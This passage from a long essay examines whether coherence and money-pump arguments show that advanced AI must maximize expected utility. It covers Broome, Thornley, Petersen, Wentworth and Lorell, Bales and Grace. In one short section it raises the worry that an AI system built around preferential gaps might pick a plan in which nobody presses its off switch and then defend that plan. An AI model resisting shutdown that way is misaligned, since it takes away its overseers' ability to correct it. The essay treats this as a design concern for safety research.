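Philosophers had met the same difficulty decades earlier, when they asked whether rationality is only a matter of consistency. David Hume held that no preference is irrational in itself, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), John Broome distinguishes extreme Humeans, who accept no further constraint on preferences, from moderate Humeans, who think some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as those that violate transitivity. Broome asks whether the moderate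 position is stable, and his answer depends on how finely one divides outcomes.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović 2024) discusses Broome's main example. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay in. His preferences are circular, yet he has a sensible reason for each.

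The usual defence of transitivity is that Maurice has four possible outcomes and not three. Staying at home as a coward is different from staying at home without cowardice, which is what he does when the alternative is Rome. His ranking is then

home without cowardice > Rome > mountaineering > home as a coward,

and the circle has gone.

But the same defence works for anyone. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he happens to hate the thought of Fiat whenever Volkswagen is on offer. He can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, and rank the first at the top of his list and the second at the bottom. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can always split A into "A rather than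 B" and "A rather than C" in the same way, so transitivity rules out nothing.

The traveller's case is similar. The option Maurice or Herb turned down is part of how he got where he is, so distinguishing outcomes by that option includes a little of his history in them.

The same method removes violations of the other axioms. In the Allais choices, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a common response: ending up with nothing is worse if one could have had a guaranteed prize. Suppose $5 million has utility 10, $1 million has 8, and nothing has 0, but nothing after turning down a certain $1 million has −20 because of the regret. In the first choice, the certain $1 million has utility 8 and the gamble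 has expected utility 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7. In the second, the chance of $5 million has expected utility 0.45 × 10 = 4.5 and the chance of $1 million has 0.5 × 8 = 4, so both popular preferences maximize expected utility.

Expected utility theory itself needs detailed outcomes, so adding detail to them is not just a trick. In the statistician Leonard Savage's version, how good an outcome is must not depend on the state of the world. "I drink lemonade this weekend" is therefore too coarse, since lemonade is better on a hot day, and the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade this weekend in hot weather". But if outcomes include everything the agent cares about, the theory becomes, in the encyclopedia's words, "effectively vacuous or impotent" as a standard of rationality.

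Describing outcomes more finely can also require an agent to have preferences over impossible options. Savage's theory requires preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including one that assigns the outcome "lemonade in hot weather" to a state in which the weather is cold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists this problem, which Broome raised, alongside the worry that the axioms become trivial, which it credits to the philosopher James Dreier.

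### Broome's limit, and Dreier's

Broome's solution is to restrict which outcomes an agent may treat as distinct. An agent may count two outcomes as distinct when the difference "makes it rational to have a preference between them", and must otherwise count them as one. He also gives an equivalent rule, under which people may divide outcomes as finely as they like but must be indifferent between any two whose difference doesn't make a preference rational. If cowardice makes an evening at home worse, Maurice may count two kinds of evening at home. If the presence of Volkswagen on the list makes no difference to how good Fiat shares are, Herb cannot count two kinds of Fiat shares, and his preferences are irrational after all.

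Under this rule, consistency alone no longer determines which preferences are irrational. Someone must also say which preferences are rational taken one at a time, and a Humean thinks that nobody can. Broome concludes that the moderate position is untenable. Filipović adds that the rule is hard to apply. In his version of the story, Maurice prefers mountaineering to staying at home because he would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to go and see some. To decide whether feeling silly makes two evenings different outcomes, we must already know whether it is rational to care about feeling silly, which the rule was supposed to settle.

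Broome's limit would exclude the twitching robot's strange utility function, assuming there is no good reason to prefer one random sequence of twitches to another. But people who worry about AI can't easily adopt this limit, because they usually allow that a very capable system could value nearly anything, including things humans find pointless. If a machine can care about something that no human has reason to care about, its outcomes may differ in ways that Broome's limit leaves out.

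In *Rational preference* (1996), Dreier tried to defend the moderate Humean without judging anyone's preferences from outside. As Filipović explains it, Dreier asks about choices that can't occur. Maurice prefers staying home without cowardice to going to Rome, and going to Rome to mountaineering, so transitivity requires him to prefer staying home without cowardice to mountaineering. Nobody can offer him that choice, because staying home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative, but he can imagine it. If he finds that he would choose mountaineering in the imagined case, he is inconsistent, however finely he divides the outcomes.

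Filipović objects that Herb can also pass this test, simply by adding that he prefers Fiat-rather-than-Renault to Volkswagen, which fits well enough with his other feelings. For an AI system there is a further obstacle, because the risk argument relies on revealed preferences and by definition no choice could reveal a preference of this sort. One would have to ask the system or look inside it.

Dividing outcomes finely also breaks the connection between coherence and avoidable losses, on which the argument about AI depends. Suppose Maurice, whose refined preferences are transitive, has a ticket for a mountaineering trip. He pays a trader a little to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and a little more to give up Rome and stay at home. The trader then offers him the mountains again. Staying at home would now be cowardly because it would mean turning down the mountains, so Maurice pays a third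 time and ends up with his original ticket. Broome thinks this is no evidence of irrationality, since the trader's offer changed what staying at home means, and the trader is in effect charging Maurice for something he already had. Filipović replies that the trader used no information that Maurice lacked.

On either view, a swindler deals in tickets and money, not in "home without cowardice". A proof that incoherent agents lose money has to describe outcomes as things one can exchange, and under that description Maurice's sensible preferences violate transitivity. Filipović keeps the coarse outcomes and accepts that transitivity isn't a universal requirement of rationality. Someone making the argument about AI can't use coarse outcomes to show that incoherent agents lose money and then switch to fine ones when somebody produces a reasonable agent with circular preferences.

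### Wentworth and Lorell's theorem

A commenter on Ngo's essay suggested that the choice between states and histories might matter less for goals far in the future. An agent pursuing a distant goal cares about most of its actions along the way only as means, so it should look like an agent that cares about states. In 2024 John Wentworth and David Lorell, two AI alignment researchers, made this idea precise in what they call a toy coherence theorem. They answer the objection that coherence rules nothing out by specifying in advance what the utility depends on.

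In the model, a system is in some state at each time step and takes an action. The state and action together determine the next state with certainty. The policy can depend only on the time and the current state, and value depends only on the state at the final time T.

The example of the traveller and her three cities shows how this produces a constraint. All journeys are now free, and each day she can stay or move to either of the other cities. Her policy is to stay in whichever city she is in. We consider her final move, where v(F), v(J) and v(B) are the values of being in each city on the last day.

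- From San Francisco she could go to San Jose or Berkeley, but she stays. This is optimal only if v(F) ≥ v(J) and v(F) ≥ v(B).
- From San Jose she also stays, which is optimal only if v(J) ≥ v(F) and v(J) ≥ v(B).
- From Berkeley she stays too, which is optimal only if v(B) ≥ v(F) and v(B) ≥ v(J).

Since v(F) ≥ v(J) and v(J) ≥ v(F), the two are equal, and v(B) equals them by the same reasoning. So staying put is optimal only if all three final states are equally good, in which case every other policy is optimal too. We therefore can't describe this traveller as caring where she ends up.

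The theorem for any number of states works similarly. If the policy leads from some starting point to a final state *x* when the system could have reached *y* instead, then *x* must be at least as good as *y* for the policy to be optimal. If a chain of such comparisons leads from every final state to every other, all the values must be equal. Otherwise, the final states fall into two or more ordered groups, and the policy is optimal for the unequal values we get by giving higher numbers to higher groups.

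The theorem has some content, but not much in this small example. The traveller's final move can follow 27 different rules, because from each of the three cities she can end up in any of the three. Only the six rules that lead from the three cities to three different destinations force the cities to have equal values. Under each of the other 21, there is at least one city she never ends up in, so one can give that city a value of 0 and the others 1. If ties for the best city aren't allowed, only three rules remain: always finishing in San Francisco, always finishing in San Jose, or always finishing in Berkeley. Her earlier moves are unrestricted because she can reach any city on the last day. If journeys took longer or some cities were hard to leave, a preference for Berkeley would affect her earlier moves as well.

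The proof also uses what she would do in cities where she may never be. Someone who only watches her spend a month in San Francisco can suppose that she likes it best. To rule this out, they must know that she would also have stayed in San Jose or Berkeley if she had started there. The conclusion also applies only to utilities over final states. If utility can depend on where she started, her policy is ideal for a person who wants to end up where she began, which is an intelligible goal about histories.

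### Paying her by the day

The result depends on there being no reward before the end. Suppose ending in Berkeley is worth 10 and ending in any other city is worth nothing, but the traveller also gets 11 each time she stays where she is. With five moves left in San Francisco, she earns 5 × 11 = 55 if she always stays, and 4 × 11 + 10 = 54 if she moves once, to Berkeley. Always staying, which was not optimal for any unequal values of the final states, is now optimal even though those values differ.

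This works only if the daily reward is large enough. If it were 1, she would earn 5 by staying and 4 + 10 = 14 by moving to Berkeley. Wentworth and Lorell therefore conclude that if one can describe an incoherent system as a utility maximizer at all, short-range rewards must dominate its behavior.

A daily reward that depends only on which city she is in would not work either. Her last move still implies that the three final values are equal. Given that, her move the day before affects only that day's payment, and since she stays put whichever of the three cities she is in, the payments must be equal too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier move. To make her policy optimal in a world with unequal values, the reward has to depend on the move itself, that is, on where she was yesterday as well as where she is today. Even this minimal dependence on history is enough to make the theorem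 fail.

Wentworth and Lorell compare this with electric fields. For any field, some arrangement of charges would produce it, so a physicist who knows nothing about the charges can't rule out any field. In empty space, though, only certain fields can occur. They think of coherence as a constraint that applies at a distance from whatever the system cares about directly.

They call their result a toy mainly because it involves no uncertainty. It would be fairly easy to add actions with random effects to the model. It is much harder to allow for a system that doesn't know what state it is in, as real systems usually don't. The proof assigns a value to being in each state at each earlier time, and that no longer makes sense when the system can't tell which state it is in. One would also want to derive the system's beliefs, not just its values, from its behaviour, which the theorem doesn't attempt.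 They expect the result to extend to systems that fall slightly short of the optimum. If the traveller's final move never loses her more than some small amount ε, then no two cities can differ in value by more than ε.

Wentworth and Lorell say that the complaint about every system maximizing some utility function usually comes from ignorance of what coherence means. They make an exception for Shah, who by his own account knew that the point was misleading in isolation and used it to make a different one. Their theorem does answer anybody who thinks that coherence can never rule anything out. One fixes the outcomes first, then asks whether the behaviour fits, and some behaviour doesn't. (Requiring the utility function to be simple is another way to get a claim that could be false.)

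Shah's separate point still holds because the theorem is conditional. If a system is optimizing for a distant outcome and isn't indifferent between the possibilities, its policy can't look like the stay-at-home traveller's. But the proof doesn't show that a capable system will be optimizing for a distant outcome. Suppose an engineer finds that no assignment of unequal values to final states fits a system's choices. The theorem is consistent with the system pursuing a distant goal badly, and equally with it having no such goal and doing well at something more immediate, such as giving a good answer to the current question.

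A system that passes the test may not have a distant goal either. The one-line program "go to Berkeley" is consistent with valuing some outcomes more than others, because it always ends in the same city. But it doesn't steer towards Berkeley, just as the one-line delivery cart didn't steer towards dry parcels.

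## Whether avoiding sure losses requires maximizing expected utility

Step 2 of the standard argument is the claim that an agent that avoids dominated strategies must maximize expected utility. This claim could be false only if someone fixes the outcomes in advance, for instance as sums of money or goods to trade. Writers on AI risk have often said that "coherence theorems" prove this step. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Elliott Thornley (EJT) replied that no theorem does.

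The philosopher Thornley denies the fairly weak claim that any agent who can't be represented as maximizing expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one possible situation. The situation doesn't have to be likely.

### What the theorems prove

Four results come up most often.

- *Von Neumann–Morgenstern*: This theorem takes probabilities as given and assumes the four axioms for preferences among lotteries. It proves that an agent ranks lotteries by expected utility if and only if it satisfies all four.
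- *Savage*: This theorem assumes a different list of axioms, for preferences among acts whose results depend on the state of the world. It proves that the agent acts as if it had both a utility function and probabilities, and it derives the probabilities from the preferences.
- *Bolker–Jeffrey*: This theorem assumes axioms of a similar kind for preferences among propositions, such as "it rains" or "I take my umbrella". It proves that some combination of probabilities and utilities represents those preferences.
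- *Dutch book*: These arguments assume that an agent will accept any bet that looks fair given its degrees of belief. They prove that someone can sell the agent a set of bets with a guaranteed loss if and only if its degrees of belief violate the laws of probability.

Unlike the first three results, Dutch book arguments concern losses, but they constrain only beliefs, so an agent with coherent probabilities can still violate the axioms for preferences.

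The complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky cites, comes closest to showing that avoiding sure losses requires maximizing expected utility. It proves that a policy avoids domination if and only if it maximizes expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

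Money-pump arguments, like the one about the traveller who pays to go in circles, are supposed to show why an agent needs to satisfy the axioms. Thornley points out that their conclusions are not theorems, because they depend on assumptions about how an agent behaves over a series of trades. The most thorough collection of these arguments is a 2022 book by the philosopher Johan Gustafsson. He gives a money pump against incomplete preferences, then assumes completeness when arguing for the other three axioms, so if his argument for completeness fails, the other axioms lose their support too.

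### The egg and the album

Completeness is a substantive requirement, even though an agent that has to choose will choose something. An agent can lack a preference between two options without being indifferent between them, and a small bonus reveals the difference. If someone is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars, adding a dollar to either pot will make her prefer that pot. If she can't decide between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, adding a dollar to the egg may not make her prefer the egg. Thornley calls this lack of preference without indifference a preferential gap.

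Let A be the egg, A− the egg minus a dollar, and B the album. She prefers A to A−, and has no preference between B and either of them. No utility function represents these preferences. If having no preference between two options means that they have equal utility, then U(A) = U(B) = U(A−). But she prefers A to A−, which requires U(A) > U(A−).

Now suppose she owns the egg, and a trader offers her the album in exchange. She has no preference, so she may accept. The trader then offers to return the egg in exchange for the album and a dollar. Again she has no preference and may accept, which leaves her with A− when she could have kept A.

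Her preferences allow this loss but don't require it. She can avoid it by never choosing an option that is worse than one she has already turned down. Once she has traded the egg for the album, she refuses to trade the album for the egg minus a dollar. She ends up with either the egg or the album, and there is nothing on offer that she prefers to either.

Following the rule never requires her to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what trades are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turns down X to reach a choice between Y and Z, and the rule forbids Y because she prefers X to Y. She then has to take Z, which goes against her preferences only if she prefers Y to Z. But in that case, by transitivity, she also prefers X to Z. She would have foreseen that both later options were worse than X and taken X in the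 first place.

Gustafsson rejects rules of this kind. He holds that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, so an egg she gave up earlier can't count against A− now. Thornley replies that an argument about AI needs a prediction, not a standard of rationality. It would have to show that advanced systems won't let past offers affect their choices, and a system with a memory has a good reason to let them. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) think the rule also casts doubt on Gustafsson's principle as a standard of rationality.

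### What the commenters objected to

Several readers thought Thornley's title was wrong. One of them uses "coherence theorem" loosely, for any proof that an agent who follows certain principles will have a certain property, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem obviously qualifies. He compared the essay to one called "There are no voting impossibility theorems" that defines such theorems so strictly that none exist.

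This objection is about the name. Thornley answered that people can use the name for whatever they like, but under any definition, the theorems either don't exist or don't support the conclusion about AI. He had also quoted people making the claim he denies. For example, Omohundro's 2008 paper describes the expected utility theorem as if it were about "vulnerabilities" that make a system lose resources for no benefit.

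Yudkowsky tried to supply the missing theorem in the comments. He argued that he could charge an agent with circular preferences a penny for each trade around the circle. If the agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a circle, and he didn't expect it to object. He then used the complete class theorem to finish the argument. But an agent that follows the rule refuses any swap that would leave it with something worse than it turned down earlier. As another commenter said, someone who can't compare two goods may well have a reason to refuse a swap, unlike someone who is indifferent between them.

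Yudkowsky also objected that an agent can be dominated by passing up free money, not only by paying it out. This is a fair test, but an agent with a gap in her preferences can pass it. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and there is a dollar taped to the left box. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) argues that rationality requires her to take the left box, even though, however the coin landed, she has no preference between what each box would give her. The left box gives her an even chance of the egg plus a dollar or the album plus a dollar, and each of these is better than the same item without the dollar. She can accept this argument and still be unable to choose between the egg and the album.

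Two other objections led Thornley to make some concessions. The first was about uncertainty. Suppose an agent turns down $10 for a lottery ticket with an even chance of $30 or nothing. The ticket loses, and somebody offers $9 for it as a souvenir. The rule forbids the agent to accept, because $9 is worse than the $10 it turned down. Thornley agreed that this was absurd and restricted the rule to cases where the agent has learned nothing relevant since its earlier choice.

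The other objection was about transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has a gap between A and C. It may start by choosing C over A, then pay a penny to exchange C for B and another to exchange B for A. It ends up with A, minus two pennies. If it knows the trades in advance, it will foresee this loss and choose A at the start. But Thornley had become less sure that we should assume so much foresight when predicting what AI systems will do. Without it the money pump works, so he allowed that there may be reason to expect transitive preferences, though he didn't make the same concession about completeness.

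### Do the gaps close?

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) turns the rule into a formal theory. An agent that follows this theory compares whole plans, removes those that are worse than some other available plan, and picks any remaining plan, as long as no other remaining plan was better at an earlier stage. Petersen proves that this agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

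Comparing plans matters when a series of trades leads to something better instead of something worse. Suppose the owner of the egg can trade it for the album, and then trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. If she accepts only trades she strictly prefers, she will refuse the album and never get the dollar. Petersen's agent sees at the start that keeping the egg is worse than ending up with the egg and a dollar, so it takes the album. After that, it may either keep the album or trade it for the egg and the dollar.

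The main worry about such rules is that, after enough choices, they could make an agent with incomplete preferences behave like one with complete preferences. For example, after giving up the egg for the album, the agent has to refuse the egg minus a dollar, just as it would if it preferred the album.

Petersen shows that this has limits, even for an agent that keeps meeting choices it never expected. Gaps can close only if the new choices contain options that weren't available before, and even then some gaps always remain. For example, suppose a mule can compare any two amounts of hay and any two amounts of water, but never hay with water. It can always choose freely between the largest amount of hay and the largest amount of water that it has been able to get.

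A commenter objected that Petersen had moved the problem to the initial choice. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, it acts exactly like a mule that prefers hay. This matters for Thornley's project of using preferential gaps to design AI systems that let people shut them down. If a system initially chooses a plan in which nobody presses the off switch, it may then defend that plan.

The objection is serious for the design of such systems, but it does less to rescue step 2. Some utility function will fit almost any single journey. The gap shows up only when we compare different choices. For example, the agent might pick the egg about half the time when the alternative is the album, and still pick it about half the time if taking the egg means losing a dollar. But it always prefers the egg alone to the egg minus a dollar.

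### Two people and one pizza

Wentworth and Lorell had a different reason to think that incomplete preferences lead to losses. They set it out a year before their toy theorem, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023). They treat a system with incomplete preferences as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any trade. In their example, the members are John and David, who have to share a pizza:

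| Topping | John's utility | David's utility |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either, so the committee has a preference gap between anchovy and each of the other two toppings. John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni.

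Suppose that on half of their evenings John and David have a mushroom pizza and somebody offers them anchovy, and on the other half they have anchovy and somebody offers them pepperoni. If both keep their vetoes, they eat mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, which gives John an average utility of 1.5 and David 2. If both give up their vetoes, they eat anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which gives John 2 and David 2.5. Both gain because they have in effect exchanged mushroom for pepperoni.

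If the anchovy evenings are twice as common, however, David gains nothing by giving up his veto completely, because his average utility is 7/3 either way. Both can gain if they instead toss a coin when they sign the contract, and David gives up his veto only if it lands heads. On average they then eat anchovy two thirds of the time and pepperoni one third, which raises David's utility to 8/3 and John's from 4/3 to 5/3.

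Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with incomplete preferences tend to complete them, and that avoiding dominated strategies does imply maximizing utility. They present this as an intuitive argument and list its weak points. For instance, the members ignore the future when they trade but not when they sign contracts, and they must have the same beliefs about which offers are coming.

Petersen rejects the conclusion because an agent can avoid domination by changing how it chooses, without completing its preferences. The committee loses because of its veto rule. An agent that compared whole plans would see that vetoing everything was worse for both members and would drop that plan, but it could still have several acceptable plans left.

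One commenter on Thornley's essay suggested a weaker theorem that could reconcile the two sides. An agent with transitive but incomplete preferences might behave as if, before each game, it picked a utility function at random from a set and then maximized it. The agent would prefer one option to another if every function in the set ranked it higher, and would have a preference gap if the functions disagreed. Thornley thought this sounded right and was close to a known theorem. If it is true, something like step 2 holds within each game, but the agent may maximize a different function in the next one.

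### The hidden integer

*Let's look for coherence theorems* (2023) tries to state the missing theorem precisely. A player takes a series of actions in a game whose outcome also depends on a hidden state. The conjecture is that every strategy either is dominated by another strategy or maximizes expected utility for some probabilities and some utility function that respects the player's preferences.

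The essay then refutes the conjecture with a simple game. The hidden state is a whole number. The player can refuse to play and get 0, or pick a number. If she picks the hidden number, she gets −1; otherwise, she gets +1. These figures only rank the outcomes, so −1 could stand for death and +1 for a small prize.

Refusing to play is not dominated. Whatever number she might have picked, it could have been the hidden one, and then refusing would have been better. But refusing doesn't maximize expected utility either. Let *a* be how much worse losing is than refusing, and *b* how much better winning is. Picking a number that has probability *p* of being the hidden one beats refusing if

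(1 − *p*)*b* > *pa*, or equivalently *p* < *b*/(*a* + *b*).

There are infinitely many numbers and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so however small a limit you set, some numbers have probabilities below it. Even if losing is a million times as bad as winning is good, she only needs a number with a probability below one in 1,000,001.

This player can compare all three outcomes, so her behavior isn't due to incomplete preferences. A commenter objected that she still passes up free money by refusing a bet at such good odds. The reply was that the theorem was supposed to prove that an agent must think in terms of odds, so it can't assume this. The conjecture holds for games in which only the first action matters, and the essay leaves open whether it holds for games with a fixed maximum length. The counterexample relies on an infinite range of numbers, so it is weaker evidence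 about real machines than the egg and the album, which need only three outcomes.

### Flavours or sequences of trades

Shah says that every policy maximizes some utility function, while Thornley says that some agents avoid every dominated strategy without maximizing any utility function. These claims are compatible because the two authors define utility functions over different outcomes.

Thornley explained this to a commenter who argued that decision theory concerns only external behaviour, so an agent with a memory and a rule counts as a maximizer if it behaves like one. His example is an agent that pays to trade ice cream flavours in a circle. Like Ngo's traveller, it is wasting money if its preferences are about flavours, but perhaps not if they are about sequences of trades. A coherence argument is supposed to let us predict that the agent will stop, but we can't predict that until we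 specify what its preferences are about.

We can see both claims come true for the owner of the egg. If the outcomes are A, A− and B, no utility function represents her preferences. But suppose that an outcome also includes everything she could have had and turned down. We can then give a utility of 0 to ending up with something worse than an option she turned down, and 1 to everything else:

| Her choice | What gets 1 | What gets 0 |
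|---|---|---|
| A or B | A, B | nothing |
| A− or B | A−, B | nothing |
| A or A− | A | A− |
| Keep A, or give it up and then choose between B and A− | A, B | A− |

She always gets 1, so she maximizes this function. The egg minus a dollar is worth 1 in the second row and 0 in the last, because in the last row she gave up the whole egg to get it. Similarly, Maurice's evenings at home differed depending on whether he had turned down going to the mountains.

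Shah and Thornley are both right, because Shah lets the outcomes include as much history as he needs while Thornley keeps them fixed. Step 2 fails for some agents if the outcomes are goods that a trader could exchange, and it is true but rules nothing out if they are histories. An argument that advanced AI is dangerous would need a list of outcomes short enough for step 2 to rule something out, and a reason to think that advanced AI systems have complete preferences over that list.

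### Would advanced AI avoid exploitation?

Bales also raises doubts about step 1 in his *Philosophical Studies* paper, where he finds problems with each of the three premises he identified.

Bales first denies that exploitation arguments support every axiom. He suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds when preferences are just patterns of choice, as they are in his setting, so he doesn't rely on Thornley's criticism of it. Instead, he argues that exploitation arguments fail to support continuity. An agent that violates this axiom might pay a penny to avoid a 10 percent risk of some terrible outcome, and pay the same penny to avoid a risk of 1 percent, 0.1 percent, or any smaller risk. This isn't a guaranteed loss, because the penny buys a lower risk, though the behavior may be strange. A system that treats the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad could behave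 this way, and Bales sees no clear reason to think that advanced AI won't.

He also questions whether advanced AI will avoid exploitation in the first place. There is a reasonable case that it will. Developers will put a great deal of work into making such systems competent, less capable ones will lose out, and being exploitable gets in the way of competence. But companies face strong competition too, and many of their boards decide by majority vote. Suppose the three members of a board rank three plans as follows:

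- Alice: Z, X, Y
- Bob: X, Y, Z
- Carol: Y, Z, X

When a company's board decides by majority vote, one majority may prefer X to Y, another Y to Z, and another Z to X. In principle, someone could exploit such a board, yet companies still use majority votes. Bales offers this only as a suggestive comparison. It is weak evidence about AI because boards have reasons to vote that a single machine may lack, such as sharing power among people with different interests.

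He makes a stronger case by weighing the benefit of removing an inconsistency against the effort it takes. An inconsistency does harm only if it comes up in practice, and a swindler can exploit it only if they know about it and control the right goods. A swindler may do better by lying to the AI system, and removing the inconsistency wouldn't protect the system from that. The same effort might instead go into teaching it more about finance.

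A system that designs its own successor may even have a reason to keep its inconsistent preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A successor with transitive preferences must lack at least one of these preferences. If the successor prefers A to C, it will pay to exchange C for A. The designer prefers C to A, so it will regard this as paying to make things worse.

Maximizing expected utility can also take too much computation. Imagine a system that decides which of 100 tools to buy. If the value of each tool doesn't depend on the others, the system can consider them one at a time. If the tools can affect each other's value in any way, it may have to compare all 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion sets per second. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Camara, who found that choices consistent with the axioms are feasible to compute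 for some simple classes of utility functions but not for a large class of others. A system with one of the difficult functions can maximize it approximately and violate the axioms, or it can satisfy the axioms by following a simpler function, but then it may do badly by its original one. When computation is limited, a system may therefore get more of what it wants by violating the axioms.

This doesn't show that advanced AI will be nothing like an expected utility maximizer. Bales thinks expected utility theory could still be a useful model of a system that saves computation by describing the world in less detail or by using good approximations. He suggests replacing the premise that AI will avoid exploitation with the weaker premise that development will push AI systems towards behaviour that is harder to exploit, especially in situations that they meet often or where exploitation is a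 serious risk. Many of their dealings with humans could be situations of this kind.

We couldn't predict what an AI system will do even from the original premise, because any behaviour fits some utility function. The main lesson Bales draws is that a useful argument has to restrict the utility functions that advanced AI might have. Researchers could base restrictions on how current systems work, assuming that later ones will be developed from them, or argue that successful agents tend to have simple utility functions. Either approach requires substantive knowledge about AI, which the original argument seemed not to need. Bales wonders whether this knowledge would be more informative than the expected utility model, and he recommends using the model alongside others, such as game theory and informal accounts of a system's goals.

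## Whether training and selection produce systems that care about outcomes

Some defenders of the risk argument accept that no theorem shows that capable systems must be goal-directed, and look instead for causes that could make them so. A system may have reason to repair its own inconsistencies. The way developers score systems during training, and what customers will pay for, may also make systems goal-directed. These claims could be false, so they need evidence, but if true they would help us predict how future systems will behave.

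### A force towards consistency

In a 2021 essay for AI Impacts, Katja Grace makes two objections to Shah's argument. First, she says he treats the question as a matter of logic, but a forecast depends on what is likely. Even if coherence rules out no behaviour, it could make some behaviour more likely. Second, she argues that a system isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behaviour. The system's own preferences and beliefs may conflict, which would give it a reason to change even if such a function exists.

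Her example is Assistant-Bot, which signs its owner up for a gym membership at $5 a week. It then accepts a $7 upgrade that adds morning classes, followed by a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for evenings only, when the ordinary membership cost $5. If the bot just likes agreeing to offers, it has done well. But if it prefers its owner to have a membership, a better membership and more money, and weighs these differently from one comparison to the next, it is giving away a dollar a week that it would rather keep, and has a reason to change how it chooses.

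Grace admits that it isn't obvious what an internal preference is, since people often define preferences by behaviour. She compares two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple are happy to sit and talk. In the other car, one person wants to climb a mountain, the other wants to swim in the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are standing still, but the quarrelling couple will probably settle their argument and drive off.

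An inconsistent system might repair itself, its designers or training process might make it more consistent, or more consistent rivals might drive it out. None of these requires anyone to know any theorems. Grace works through only the case of self-repair, but expects design and competition to work similarly.

Suppose a system trades coloured balls and has no settled price for a red one, so anything from ten to fifteen blue balls seems acceptable. It may sell a red ball for ten blue balls and buy it back for fifteen, losing five blue balls. Grace expects pressure towards coherence to lead such a system to a single price within the range, such as twelve. She doesn't expect it to start wanting to ride a dolphin or choose red and blue balls in some elaborate order, although a system with those preferences could be just as coherent.

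A system that stops working against itself also achieves more. Two people who want to go to different places and keep swapping the driver's seat won't get far toward either. Grace therefore thinks the repaired ball trader is more goal-directed than before, in Shah's intuitive sense. She thinks repair would rarely produce anything like his twitching robot, because AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about ordinary things such as money, points or clicks.

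The force does not act on preferences that are odd but consistent. A trader that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days loses nothing by its own standards. Its owner might still have a reason to change it, for example if she refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and it buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. But that pressure comes from her preferences and pushes the system towards whatever she wants.

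Grace doesn't conclude that advanced AI will be goal-directed, because nobody knows how strong the force towards goal-directedness is. Humans still make inconsistent choices in the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. This is weak evidence about machines, since engineers can sometimes quickly achieve what took evolution that long. Evolution may even have favoured some apparent inconsistency, because hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

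Her argument also assumes that an inconsistent system will want to become consistent, and she leaves open whether it should want this by its own standards. Bales's example of a designer with circular preferences gives a reason to doubt that it should, because a consistent successor might pay for a trade that the designer considers a loss.

Repair could also stop early, as a reader of Grace's essay suggested, if a system installed a simple fix for whatever trick was costing it money. The ball trader could remember what it sold each ball for and refuse to pay more to get it back. It would then lose nothing to the trick, even though it still had no settled price, much as the owner of the egg and the album avoids losses without ranking them. This limits how far the force pushes systems towards a single utility function. It weakens Grace's conclusion about goals less, because the patched trader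 still wastes less than it did before.

### From weak goals to strong ones

Shah and Grace disagreed less than the titles of their essays suggest. Shah accepted that the argument from coherence works if a system cares about things and those things are fairly simple. But that condition already includes goal-directedness, and he didn't think this was obvious for every capable system. He doubted that "caring about things" accurately described GPT-3, a language model from 2020. He could also imagine superintelligent expert systems, programs built around a store of specialist knowledge, that didn't care about things.

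Grace then distinguished between having goals weakly and having them strongly. A robot that twitches because of flickering, conflicting urges towards different outcomes has goals weakly, and it might turn into one that pursues some of those outcomes systematically. Shah thought this made sense, though he didn't know how strong the effect would be. He thought existing arguments were relatively weak at the earlier step, from intelligence to weak goals. Grace thought the force probably doesn't exist for systems with no goals at all. AI Impacts' April 2021 summary includes this condition, stating that the force exists "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness".

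Rob Bensinger suggested changing "imply" to "entail" in the title of Shah's essay, because in everyday speech evidence can imply something without proving it. The essay is now called *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

An earlier commenter on that essay had suggested something similar to Grace's force, that if a system is partly goal-directed, that part will tend to get rid of the rest. Shah thought this seemed right, but he was wary of talking about parts of an AI and pointed out that a proof would need assumptions about the other parts.

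### Health points

Ngo had a different objection to Grace's essay. He thought the risk argument needed an explanation of what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximizer more than it needed a stronger case for coherence. Grace says that coherence depends on the preferences a system actually has. But in a footnote on what might count as a preference, she still relies on behaviour, saying that a preference should tend to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances.

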